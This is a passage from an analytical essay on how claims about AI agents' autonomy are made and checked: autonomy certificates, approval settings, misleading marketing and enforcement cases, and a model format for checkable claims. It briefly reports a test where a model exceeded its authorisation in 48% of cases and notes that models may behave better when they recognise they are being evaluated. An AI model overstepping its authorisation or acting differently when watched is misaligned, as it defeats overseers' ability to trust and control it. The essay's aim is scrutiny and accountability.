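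The autonomy case is modeled on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, which industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use. It would set out the objectives, the arguments and evidence that the agent meets them, and the conditions under which those arguments hold. A developer could also use an autonomy case as part of a safety case. For example, proof that an agent always consults its user before acting might support a claim that it is safe for high-stakes work.

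AI safety cases are still immature. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. An autonomy case is narrower and should be easier to make, since showing that an agent waits for approval is much simpler than showing that it is safe.

The difficulty comes when users change the settings. Suppose the lender's agent has a Level 4 certificate because an employee approves its refusals. If the lender then turns on automatic approval, the agent starts working at close to Level 5, even though its model, prompts and tools haven't changed. Feng and colleagues give the model, prompts and tools as examples of the specifications that a certificate covers, but they don't mention approval settings.

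A certifier could deal with this in three ways. It could certify the most autonomous setting that a user can reach, but then many coding agents would be Level 5 and the certificate would carry little information. It could refuse Level 4 unless the vendor removes the weekend setting, which would protect borrowers, but the vendor would lose customers who want the setting for harmless jobs. Or it could write the setting into the certificate and have the software report that the certificate has lapsed whenever someone changes it. The last option seems best to me, because the lender can still change the setting and anyone who deals with the agent can see that the lender has done so.

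None of these options would detect the ten-second approvals. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an open question for Level 4 agents, and a certificate would not resolve it. They compare certificates to those that the internet company Cloudflare offers websites. A browser can automatically check a website's encryption each time it connects, but no comparable check exists for whether an employee has read a letter.

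Renewal could also be a burden. Feng and colleagues think a certificate would become invalid if the agent gained a tool that can change a database, and might become invalid if the agent moved from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. Users of general-purpose agents frequently connect new tools, often without telling the developer. A certificate would therefore suit the lender's agent, with its short list of tools, much better than a coding agent whose tools change between projects.

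No organisation appears to issue autonomy certificates yet. The TrustX framework and the AI Agent Index both use the five levels, but neither certifies that an agent will stay at its level.

### Advertising, and the people behind the automation

An advertisement for an agent usually promises that the customer can leave it to work unsupervised. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, says that customers can delegate "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". To support this, it cites a test in which OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they exceeded their authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%.

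This is better than most advertising because it names a behaviour and compares two models. The 0% is more reassuring if many cases were tested. A model with no failures in 100 cases could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as about 3%, which could mean 300 failures for a company that delegates 10,000 such tasks. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it does at work. The system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had shown, and Mowshowitz considers GPT-6 Astra to have already been highly aware of evaluation.

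The same launch page lists Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, as 72.6%. Astra may be much less likely than Sol to overstep its limits, but it still fails more than a quarter of these tasks, so a user could trust it to stay within those limits without trusting it to finish the job.

Other claims of autonomy hide human work. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, issued an order against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, but the SEC found that the vast majority of orders needed human intervention. Until September 2022, the systems Presto had installed also used another company's speech recognition.

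Presto had advertised that its system handled over 95% of orders without human intervention. In late 2023 it disclosed that workers outside the restaurants, in countries such as the Philippines, helped with more than 70% of orders. Both figures could be accurate if "human" in the first meant only the restaurant's own staff, and Presto later changed its marketing to reflect that narrower meaning. A restaurant owner who wants to save on wages might reasonably care most about the 95%, but an investor who wants to know whether the technology works needs the 70%. Presto agreed to the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances.

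Nate's app was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any shopping website, and the company's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million for it. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, and the SEC brought a civil case. They allege that workers overseas made the purchases by hand and that the true automation rate was effectively zero.

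In both cases, investigators could compare what the company had said about human work with the number of people doing it, without defining autonomy. California's regulator used the same method on Tesla's product names, and it is easier than judging how clever a system is. Investigators with legal powers can use it most easily, because a customer sees only the order that arrives.

Consumer-protection cases have concerned claims that AI can replace people. DoNotPay sold what it called a robot lawyer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 under an order that the FTC finalised in February 2025. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold conversational agents that it said could replace sales and customer service staff. Much of that complaint is about promised earnings and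 refunds, so the case may not settle how well an agent has to work before a company can call it a replacement.

### Credit for research

Companies also claim autonomy when they describe who did a piece of research. OpenAI says its AI agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do, as reported in Kahn (2026), *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. This ratio compares output, though it can sound like a measure of independence. The agents could produce three days' work whether researchers approve every experiment or nobody watches.

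The figure also depends on what counts as a day's work. If an agent runs 40 experiments that a researcher would never have bothered with, it has done many days of human labour but may have contributed very little. The ratio can't show whether OpenAI's models had reached the High threshold either, because that threshold concerns how much researchers benefit.

Mathematicians have an advantage here, since anyone with the training can check a proof, whoever wrote it. They still have to decide how to share the credit. Google DeepMind's *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) proposes standard levels that grade the autonomy of AI-assisted results separately from their novelty, and "human-AI interaction cards" that would record how people and the AI worked together.

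Grading autonomy and importance separately prevents a common confusion, because an agent can prove something trivial with no help or something important with a lot of help. The cards may turn out to be more useful than the grades. The same paper describes an attempt on 700 open problems, of which the AI solved four autonomously. That description is true of the four proofs, but it leaves out the people who had to choose the problems and sort the good answers from the bad ones.

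### What a checkable claim would specify

Most of the misleading claims discussed here left out a fact that the company could have supplied. Presto didn't say which humans it meant, and OpenAI's ratio doesn't say what people did during those three days of work. A claim about autonomy can be checked if it specifies:

- the task, including the kinds of decision within it;
- the tools and data that the agent could use;
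- the settings, including the version of the model and any automatic approval;
- the human steps, wherever the people were, with how often they happened and how long they took;
- the period that the figures cover.

The period a claim covers matters because a new model or default setting can make the claim false within months. The human steps should include work done afterwards, such as correcting mistakes, and work done by contractors.

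For the invented lender's agent, such a claim might read as follows:

> From 1 to 30 September 2026, the agent decided 15,800 requests from our customers to postpone a loan payment. It could read the request and the customer's account, change payment dates and send letters. We did not change the model during this period. The agent granted 9,800 requests, and no person reviewed them before the customer was told. On weekdays it proposed 4,400 refusals. Before each letter went out, an employee approved or overturned the refusal, usually in about ten seconds. Employees overturned 22. At weekends automatic approval was on, and the agent sent 1,600 refusals that no person had reviewed.

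An auditor could check every sentence against the lender's logs. A borrower would learn that nobody had read the letter if the refusal came on a Sunday, or how briefly someone had read it if the refusal came on a Tuesday.

A shorter claim could leave out the requests that were granted. The lender could correctly tell a regulator that a person reviews 73% of refusals, even though the agent decides 72% of all requests with no human involvement.

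Even from the long version, a reader can't tell how many of the decisions were right. To find out, the lender would have to take a random sample of grants and refusals, including weekend ones, and have someone decide each case again without seeing the agent's answer. It could then add the error rate for each kind of decision and the sample size.
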